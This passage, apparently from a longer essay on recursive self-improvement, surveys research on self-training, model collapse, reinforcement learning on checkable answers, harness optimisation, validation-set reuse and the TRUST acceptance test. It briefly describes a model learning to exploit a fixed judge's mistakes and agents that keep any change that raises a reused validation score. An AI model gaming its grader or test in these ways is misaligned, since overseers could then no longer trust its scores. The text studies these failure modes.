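If a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt, and it writes eight solutions to each problem, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A perfect checker would therefore find at least one correct solution for about 83% of the problems, and the next version of the model could train only on the correct solutions.

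This depends on how the successes are distributed. If the model solves a third of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 20%, but eight attempts at each problem yield a correct solution for only a third of them, and more attempts would hardly help.

Without a checker, a common substitute is to keep the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%. In a vote among a thousand samples, the most frequent wrong answer almost always wins. Training on that answer then pushes the frequency of the right answer from 30% towards zero.

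The blog post *Recursive Improvement* describes a 2025 experiment in which voting worked. The model multiplied longer and longer numbers, training each time on its own filtered answers. Without the filter, performance stayed perfect for a few rounds and then collapsed. The post says that adding voters drives the chance of a mistake towards zero, but this holds only if the right answer is the most common one. Making each new problem only slightly harder helps keep the right answer the most common.

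Voting can also raise the average score while eliminating some correct answers from the model's output. Suppose the right answer is the model's most common answer on six problems out of ten, appearing in 40% of attempts, but on the other four it appears in only 30% and a wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy is then 36%. Training the model to give only its most common answer to each problem raises this to 60%. Before training, a hundred attempts at any of the ten problems would almost certainly have included a right answer, but the trained model always gets four of them wrong.

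### Games, filtered solutions and self-set tasks

In a board game, the rules determine who won, so a program can generate its own reliable scores. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. For each position, its network outputs a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the result. Before moving, the program explores about 800 continuations and records the share of them, π, that begin with each move. These shares usually make a better guide than the network's first guess. After the game, the result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training lowers:

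loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The network learns to predict the result and to reproduce the outcome of the search without searching. The next search starts from the improved network and finds better moves. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's AI chips. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as the main example of their puzzle, because the rules and the algorithm can be described briefly but the trained network is large and superhuman. The rules already implied most of what the network learned, but working it out took an enormous amount of computation.

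Some problems given to language models come with known answers, which can take the place of a game result. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the solutions whose answers matched an answer key supplied by people, trained the original model on them, and used the trained model to write the next round of solutions. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained on the answers alone.

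Checking solutions against an answer key doesn't separate good reasoning from lucky guesses. Those questions had five options, so if a model reasons soundly on 10% of them and guesses on the rest, 28% of its solutions pass, and nearly two thirds of those are guesses. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) warns that training on such solutions teaches the model faulty reasoning, which builds up over several rounds. To prevent this, it keeps a solution only if every step passes an automatic check.

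Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model set the problems as well. Each task comes from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the program to get the correct output, and runs it twice to check that the output doesn't vary. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

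One model both sets and solves the tasks, with a separate reward for each role. A correct solution earns 1. Setting a task earns 1 − s, where s is the share of several attempts at the task that succeed, but a task earns nothing if all or none of the attempts succeed. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved seven times earns 0.125. The reward therefore favours tasks that the model can only just solve, and the tasks can get harder as it improves.

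The scores below are averages over three sets of coding problems and six sets of maths problems, none of which Zhao and colleagues used in training:

| Starting model | Coding before | Coding after | Maths before | Maths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
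| Llama3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The 7B Coder averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Maths scores improved even though all the training tasks were about code, and these gains were larger in the larger Qwen Coder models.

However, "zero data" refers only to this last stage of training, since all the models had already learned from human text and code. The general Qwen2.5-7B model's maths score rose from 27.5 to 38.4. The version its developer had tuned to follow instructions scored 37.0, so much of the gain may come from abilities that other further training also brings out. The result still shows that a model can supply its own problems if something reliable checks the answers.

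### When the model is its own grader

Many tasks have no checker, so researchers often ask the model to judge its own work. This can help if it judges solutions better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage as the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the solutions the model's own check favours − accuracy of all its solutions

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the check accepts 16 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so about 33% of the accepted solutions are right, compared with 20% of all solutions, a gap of 13 points. If the check accepted the same share of right and wrong solutions, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted solutions would teach the model nothing useful.

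Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of open models. On maths problems, the gap was almost zero for the smallest models, and often negative. With some methods of asking a model to judge its answers, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. On factual questions, the gap was under one percentage point for every model size, including a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against.

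A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Sudoku should be the ideal case, because checking a grid is much easier than filling it in. On 4 by 4 puzzles, however, the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero. The 72-billion-parameter version had a gap of 17 points and solved 8.8% of the puzzles.

If the check in the 20% example stayed equally good, each round would double the odds of a right solution, and accuracy would rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. In Song and colleagues' experiments on school-level maths, however, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first-round improvement in accuracy came from learning the required answer format. In these loops, the ratio r between successive gains was well below 1.

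Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Over the rounds, it rose for small k but fell for large k, as in the voting example. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how self-grading can help a model without giving it new information. Training moves probability towards the responses that the model rates highest, which they call sharpening. In their simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response.

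This is useful because choosing the most likely next step each time does not always produce the most likely response. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, with probability 0.6, or step B, with probability 0.4. After A, the model splits its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each full solution has a probability of 0.06. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full solution has a probability of 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next step chooses A and misses the most likely solution. Finding the most likely response can be very hard, even though it is easy to calculate the probability of any given response.

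Huang, Block and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Keeping the most likely of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, and training on responses selected this way kept some of the benefit. Their proofs also show that the original model must give good responses enough probability, a condition called coverage. If a good response appears once in a million samples, a batch of 50 will almost never contain one. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this requirement in their theory. No version of sharpening helps if the response that the model rates highest is wrong.

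The grader can also drift. Li and colleagues trained a judge to infer what a user wanted and decide whether a reply met those wishes. They trained each new version on the previous version's judgements of the same set of replies. The judge accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although each round's criticisms looked plausible. A fixed judge would not drift, but a model trained against it could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

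### Model collapse

If a model trains repeatedly on its own text without any selection, sampling errors accumulate. Suppose a word appears on average once in every thousand words. A sample of a thousand words will miss it 37% of the time, and a model that copies the word frequencies in that sample will never produce it again. Each further round of training can lose more rare words in the same way.

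Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on earlier models' output became worse at predicting real text. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours. The damage was minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round.

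Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed only what happens to the old data. In their analysis of linear regression, replacing the data in each round adds the same amount of expected error every time, so the error after ten rounds is ten times that of the first. If each round's data instead joins the pile, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data in round i, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i². The total is then at most:

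1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 times the error of the first round

Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Li and colleagues note that collapse is strongest when generated data progressively replaces real data.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that the error can vanish even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. In their simple model, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, where α is the share of real data in that round's mixture. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, which approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original.

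But a model can avoid collapse without improving. Zenil and colleagues argue that training a model to match a distribution, whether its own or that of human text, does nothing to make it better than its source. Improvement needs some criterion that can prove the current model wrong.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides such a criterion, and it clearly raises scores. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

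Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used pass@k to compare models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one comparison on 30 competition problems, with 1,024 attempts at each, the original model solved every problem the trained one did, plus four more. This suggests that training concentrated probability on solutions the model could already find and lost some rarer ones.

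With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of those problems. They saw the same pattern on coding problems, where guessing rarely works. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the reasoning as well as the answer, and the trained model stayed ahead on competition maths however many attempts they allowed.

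Longer training on more varied tasks also enabled a model to succeed at some tasks that it had previously failed however many attempts it had. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including maths, code and logic puzzles. Single-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzles rose by 54.8 percentage points. The gains were smallest where the original model was already strong.

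These results may be compatible. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. Much of the earlier evidence came from maths and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

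The distinction is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. A test of the whole task would show a new ability, although the model could already do every step.

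Better verification may extend the gains. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a model to find flaws in plausible but wrong solutions. The teacher is a copy of the model that can see a reference solution. The paper reports that when the improved verifier gives feedback during the solver's training, the solver progresses beyond the usual plateau of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The evidence covers only maths and scientific reasoning, and the reference solutions supply outside information.

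### One model as agent, optimiser and evaluator

Open-ended research has no answer key, so Lee, Xu and colleagues used copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, both to do the work and to judge it. Their paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (October 2026), covers research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. One copy, the optimiser, writes a workflow that assigns roles to a team of agents and specifies what they report to each other. Other copies carry out the task, and another, the evaluator, compares the result with the best so far. The optimiser then uses the evaluator's comments to revise the workflow.

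After this search, Lee and colleagues run the best workflow for each task 18 times, and the evaluator ranks the results. They then train the model on the records of up to 15 top-ranked runs per task. They remove the workflow from the main agent's instructions in these records so that the model learns to organise the work without being told how. The new model then takes over all three roles. The first cycle used 119 runs from eight tasks.

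Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the final results but took no part in training. On three tasks kept out of training, they preferred the first-cycle model's work to the original's in 53.9% of judgements and the second-cycle model's in 69.9%. The first figure averages results of 48.3%, 45.0% and 68.3%, so the model improved clearly on only one of the three tasks. Lee and colleagues also ran public benchmarks:

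| Measure | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, average score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers delivered | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| MLR-Bench, score per delivered paper | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks passed | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks passed | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

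Each MLR-Bench task requires a complete machine learning paper, and a missing paper scores zero. The average score rose only because the model finished more papers. The papers it finished scored slightly lower. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so this doesn't prove that quality fell, but there is no sign that it rose. AstaBench, another research benchmark, showed the same pattern. Scores on the two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, fell slightly, by about as much as they varied between repeated runs.

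The changes in the model's other two roles, evaluator and optimiser, are more relevant to recursive improvement, because Lee and colleagues trained the model only on carrying out tasks. The evaluator's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. When the original model carried out workflows from both generations, those found by the first-cycle system won 64% of comparisons. The trained model had also run and judged the trials during that search, so a better optimiser may not explain the whole improvement.

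The loop was not closed in Li and colleagues' sense either, because GPT-5.5 had written the tasks and the agents ran real programs, whose errors and outputs gave them information that the weights did not contain. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model in 60.8% of judgements, a wider margin than the first-cycle model had achieved over the original. Compounding would produce growing gains like these, but two cycles and three test tasks are too few to distinguish it from chance.

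## Choosing by a finite test: chance gains and reused validation data

A validation score is an average over a limited number of examples, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. A search that tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score therefore tends to keep one whose score was raised by chance. This happens even if the test measures exactly the right ability.

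### Chance gains

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and an agent tries 100 changes to its training recipe, none of which has any effect. The agent tests each resulting model on 1,000 fresh questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring change will look about 4 points better even though it does nothing. The chance gain is 2.4 points with 10 changes and 5.1 with 1,000. Adding questions reduces it slowly. With 100 changes, cutting it from 4 points to 1 requires testing each change on 16,000 questions.

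When some changes help, the one with the highest score is still the best choice, but its score overstates how much it helps. Suppose the true effects of the changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 changes would appear to add 4.7 points but would really add 1.3.

Many searches, including autoresearch, keep every change that beats the current version. Suppose 5 of the 100 changes each add 2 points and the other 95 do nothing. About 47 of the useless changes will score above 50%, along with four or five of the useful ones, so nine in ten of the accepted changes are useless. A change that makes the model 1 point worse would also pass about a quarter of the time. If the search instead requires a gain of two standard errors, it keeps about two useless changes and one useful one, and rejects the other four useful ones.

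Testing the old and new versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one version is right on 10% of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.0 point. It would be 2.2 points if each version had its own set of questions.

Agents add further noise, because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had language models edit another agent's harness, then scored each final version on tasks that the search could not access. They measured gain as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the edits closed. They also scored the same harness twice, and estimated that differences below 0.066 cannot be distinguished from noise on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research using a fixed set of documents. Three of the ten optimisers they compared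 had gains smaller than that.

In most runs, the submitted harness's score on the test tasks was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Chance gains would produce this pattern, but so would harder test tasks, and Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot tell which was responsible.

### When later proposals depend on earlier scores

At 1,000 fresh questions per trial, a session of 700 experiments like Karpathy's would need 700,000 questions. Fresh text for measuring bits per byte is plentiful, but problems with reliable answers are not, so most searches use the same validation set throughout. Reusing the set adds little error if all the candidates are fixed in advance, but it is a bigger problem when the scores of earlier candidates influence later ones.

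A program can score well above 50% on a validation set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions without knowing anything about them. It submits 100 lists of random answers, receives a score for each, and reverses all the answers in any list that scores below 50%. The lists are then right on about 51.3% of the questions on average, purely by chance, and the best is right on about 54%. The program then combines the lists by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined list scores about 60% on the validation set because the small chance advantages add up, but it would still score about 50% on new questions.

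Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about public leaderboards for machine learning competitions. Their remedy, the Ladder rule, reveals a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score. Blum and Hardt proved that under this rule the error in the best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

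In the yes-or-no example, suppose the best score so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points. More than nine times out of ten, none of the 100 random lists would pass, and the program would get almost no information from its submissions. But a real improvement of 2 points would also be missed 97% of the time.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works freely with the training data but can query the held-out data only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out examples. If the results differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the held-out result with random noise added. The idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of protecting personal data. An answer that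 hardly depends on any one example reveals little about chance patterns in the sample, so later proposals cannot fit those patterns closely. The protection is limited because each held-out result the program returns uses up part of a fixed allowance.

A simpler approach is to keep some examples out of the search. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) chooses among finished harnesses by a score from the search data, then uses a separate test set only once, for the final report. This gives an unbiased measurement of one search. But if the result influences another round of changes, that set has become validation data, and the next round needs a new test set.

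### Evidence that reuse can do little harm

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether years of reusing the same few test sets had badly inflated the reported accuracy of image classifiers. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the gains of newer models over older ones were larger on the new images than on the old. If those gains had come from fitting the old test sets, they should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

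Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while Kaggle hid their scores on another part until the end. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that good models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the noise in comparisons between them, as with the models that disagree on only 10% of questions. The test sets were also large. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the best of 100 useless changes would look only about half a point better.

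A self-improving agent may lack these protections. Its validation set may contain only a few dozen tasks, because each one takes a long agent run, and the agent can test changes day and night. It may read the tasks it failed and write what it learned from them into its own instructions or memory. Kaggle's entrants had a reason not to chase the visible score, because they knew a hidden one would decide the prizes. An agent that keeps any change that scores higher has no such reason, and it builds later changes on the ones it keeps.

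### Controlling the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) treats each decision to keep a change as a statistical test. Its method, TRUST, applies to changes in an agent's harness, not in the language model's weights.

The paper on TRUST compares it with a greedy rule that keeps any edit that raises the validation score. In one programming run, a proposed edit told the agent to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first example. On 40 validation problems, four scores improved, two got worse and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, a gain of 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7 points. The greedy rule accepted the edit, but performance on the test problems fell.

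TRUST limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of:

accepted edits that lower the true score by at least ε / all accepted edits

A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. Gao and colleagues set the tolerated loss ε to 10 points and the limit on the rate to 30%.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that an edit lowers the score by 10 points or more. TRUST starts with a stake of 1 and runs the old and new versions on the same questions. If it bets half the stake on each question, it multiplies the stake by 1.61 when only the new version is right, by 0.5 when only the old version is right, and by 1.06 when they tie. If the edit does lower the score by 10 points or more, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. TRUST accepts the edit as soon as the stake reaches a required level. In practice, it averages four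 stakes that use bets of different sizes.

By default, TRUST spreads the 30% allowance evenly over 30 rounds, so the first edit has to reach a stake of 100. The required stake falls as more edits are accepted, reaching 20 after four acceptances, because the limit applies to a proportion. A language model also reads each edit and the history of earlier ones, and assigns more of the allowance to edits that look promising. It does this before the validation run, so poor judgement can waste the allowance without breaking the guarantee.

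Each round draws up to 40 questions from the same pool of 200, so over 30 rounds an average question comes up about six times. TRUST makes the bets slightly less favourable to account for this reuse. The guarantee holds only if reuse makes bad edits look better by no more than this correction allows. With the settings in the main experiment, an edit that truly lowers the score by 10 points or more must still appear to lower it by at least 8, on average, on reused questions. Gao and colleagues do not provide a way to check this assumption from the data.

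They tested TRUST with two language models on HotpotQA and DROP, which test question answering from written passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The table gives the gain in points on 300 separate test questions, averaged over five runs, and the percentage of accepted edits that failed to raise the test score:

| Benchmark and model | Greedy gain | TRUST gain | Greedy, inferior edits | TRUST, inferior edits |
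| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.87 | 11.58 | 64.67% | 10.00% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.66 | 27.72 | 44.67% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.24 | 31.47 | 35.28% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.15 | 17.22 | 37.38% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.89 | 34.55 | 41.08% | 0% |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.03 | 26.53 | 50.44% | 6.67% |
| Average | 23.64 | 24.84 | 45.59% | 2.78% |

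TRUST accepted far fewer inferior edits than the greedy rule, and its final performance was no lower on average, though the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six settings. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 4.96 with the greedy rule.

Testing each edit separately, without TRUST's control across rounds, achieves much of this benefit. PACE, an earlier method that does this, gained an average of 22.40 points, and only 1.1% of the edits it accepted were inferior. Two stricter methods, which limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, accepted almost no edits and gained 0 and 2.8 points.

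TRUST also rejected most of the good edits. It accepted about 14% of the proposals that raised the test score, compared with 51% for the greedy rule. It could still succeed after missing so many partly because Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses in the starting harness, so a few large repairs were available. In a system where each remaining improvement would raise the score by a point or less, 40 questions would rarely be enough to recognise one.

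The 2.78% is a measured result, not a figure the method guarantees. An edit could lower the score by 9 points without counting towards the 30% limit. The measurement is also noisy, since an edit with no real effect would appear inferior on about half of all test sets. The correction for reuse seemed to help. Without it, the share of inferior edits on HotpotQA with DeepSeek rose from 10% to 23%, and the gain fell from 11.58 to 10.97 points.

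### Whether harness gains carry over to new tasks

TRUST's test questions came from the same benchmarks as its validation questions. A harness that is better in general should also help with less familiar tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, looked for such gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used 45 tasks to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The percentages of test tasks solved were:

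| Model | Original harness | Improved harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

One test task is worth 2.9 points, so the experiment could have missed a small real gain, but it showed no sign of a large one. Wang and colleagues also ran the search and the final test on the same 89 tasks and let the agent see whether its solutions passed. Harness improvement raised the average from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five independent attempts with the original harness and keeping any that passed gave 82.0%. Some of the gains that earlier papers attributed to better harnesses may therefore have come from extra attempts at the same tasks.

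Ursekar and colleagues did find held-out gains on Terminal-Bench. With Claude Opus 5 as the optimiser, the best set-up raised the success rate from 24% to about 46%, closing 29% of the gap to a perfect score. Their target agent started much lower than Wang and colleagues' did, which left more to fix, and Opus 5 is newer than any model in Wang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiments. The weakest optimiser, GPT-5.6 Terra, produced almost no gain.

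In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model saw how its harness performed on five games and revised it twice. Over 27 such series, the average score rose by 8.42 points on those five games but by only 2.80 (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35) on 20 others. Scores on the two groups of games were about the same before the revisions.

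The models never went back to an earlier version. If they had kept whichever of their three versions scored highest on the five games, the average gain on the other 20 would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. So choosing by even a small, noisy test would have worked better than always keeping the latest version. Lehmann and Vahdati also cite an experiment in SEAGym, another test environment, where a search completed 39 of 40 harness updates while success on test tasks fell by 14.5 points.

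Wang and colleagues got much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 by letting the agent adapt its harness separately to each game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 when it made repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Adapting the harness is useful if an agent has time to practise a task, but the result does not show that a harness adapted to one game would help with the next.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured how far gains extend beyond the original tasks. They ran three methods of harness improvement on six games and tested the results on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. The last row covers only one of the methods, HyperAgents:

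| Test tasks | Comparisons in which the score rose |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks the agent had already practised | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs a similar skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different skill | 5 of 8 |

The scores on practised tasks compare the agent's first attempt with a later one, made after it had worked on other tasks. The later attempt was worse in eight cases, so later edits sometimes undid earlier progress. The gains on new tasks at the same difficulty are more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' results, though new tasks from a game's generator may be more alike than separate command-line tasks are. Two of the games had only five test tasks at each setting, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

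Transfer between games depended on the direction and the method. All three methods carried gains from the game Hero to Sweepmine but did slightly worse in the opposite direction. Agents that HyperAgents improved on Combat did better on Farm than those it improved on Farm itself, whereas practising on Combat with AHE made the agent worse at Farm.

In Combat, agents scored much higher after practising on varied tasks than on a single task. When HyperAgents improved its agent on different tasks of medium difficulty, the agent scored 1.433 on new medium tasks and 1.314 on hard ones. When it used one fixed task, the agent scored 0.772 and 0.507. In Hero, varied practice also helped on hard tasks, but on medium ones the agent that had practised on a single task scored slightly higher, 0.100 against 0.085.

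## When a better score does not mean a more capable model

A validation set with unlimited questions would remove gains due to chance, but a model could still score higher without becoming more capable, because the score might exactly measure something other than capability, or only part of it. The third premise therefore needs evidence that scores track capability even when chance doesn't affect them.

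### When prediction loss tracks ability

Prediction loss has a good record as a guide to what a language model can do. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters and text, and researchers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one for N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

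The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss, in nats per token, that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. They chose a smaller model and more text to lower the loss, and Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 67.5% compared with about 60% for Gopher.

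Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the link between loss and task performance more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and type of architecture. Models with the same loss got about the same results on 12 sets of tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on.

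On eight of the sets, results improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved as it fell further. The threshold on the exam questions remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause it.

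This is a problem for an outer loop that trains small models to save compute. The 28 smaller models in one of the experiments, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, scored close to chance on those four sets. A search using such models could rank recipes by loss but would provide no direct evidence of how the recipes affect exam performance.

The same drop in average loss can also come from very different improvements. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on those tokens by 2.2 nats, but the average loss by only 0.0022. Another training recipe could achieve the same reduction by making every token very slightly easier to predict, with hardly any effect on arithmetic. Du and colleagues' results suggest that models with the same loss mostly have similar abilities when they share their data, tokenizer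 and architecture. An outer loop may change all three, and the weak correlations that Schaeffer and Koyejo found across tokenizers show that loss can then be a much poorer predictor of ability.

### Equal losses, unequal models

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately produced two models with nearly equal losses and different abilities. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained two transformers with 235 million parameters until both were close to it. One had ordinary training, while the other had an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks. To compare the models, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a grammatical feature of the text from each model's internal representations:

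| Model | Loss | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% |

The last row is a hypothetical model that looks up the correct probability for every word. It has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy, because the probabilities alone are less useful to the classifier than a trained network's representations.

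The experiment shows that the loss does not determine ability, but it doesn't show that large differences in ability between models with the same loss are common. Developers don't normally train models to be less useful, and Liu and colleagues note that reaching the lowest possible loss on real text is currently too hard. Large differences may be more likely in an automated search, which can select recipes that a person would never have written, as the DiscoPOP loss shows.

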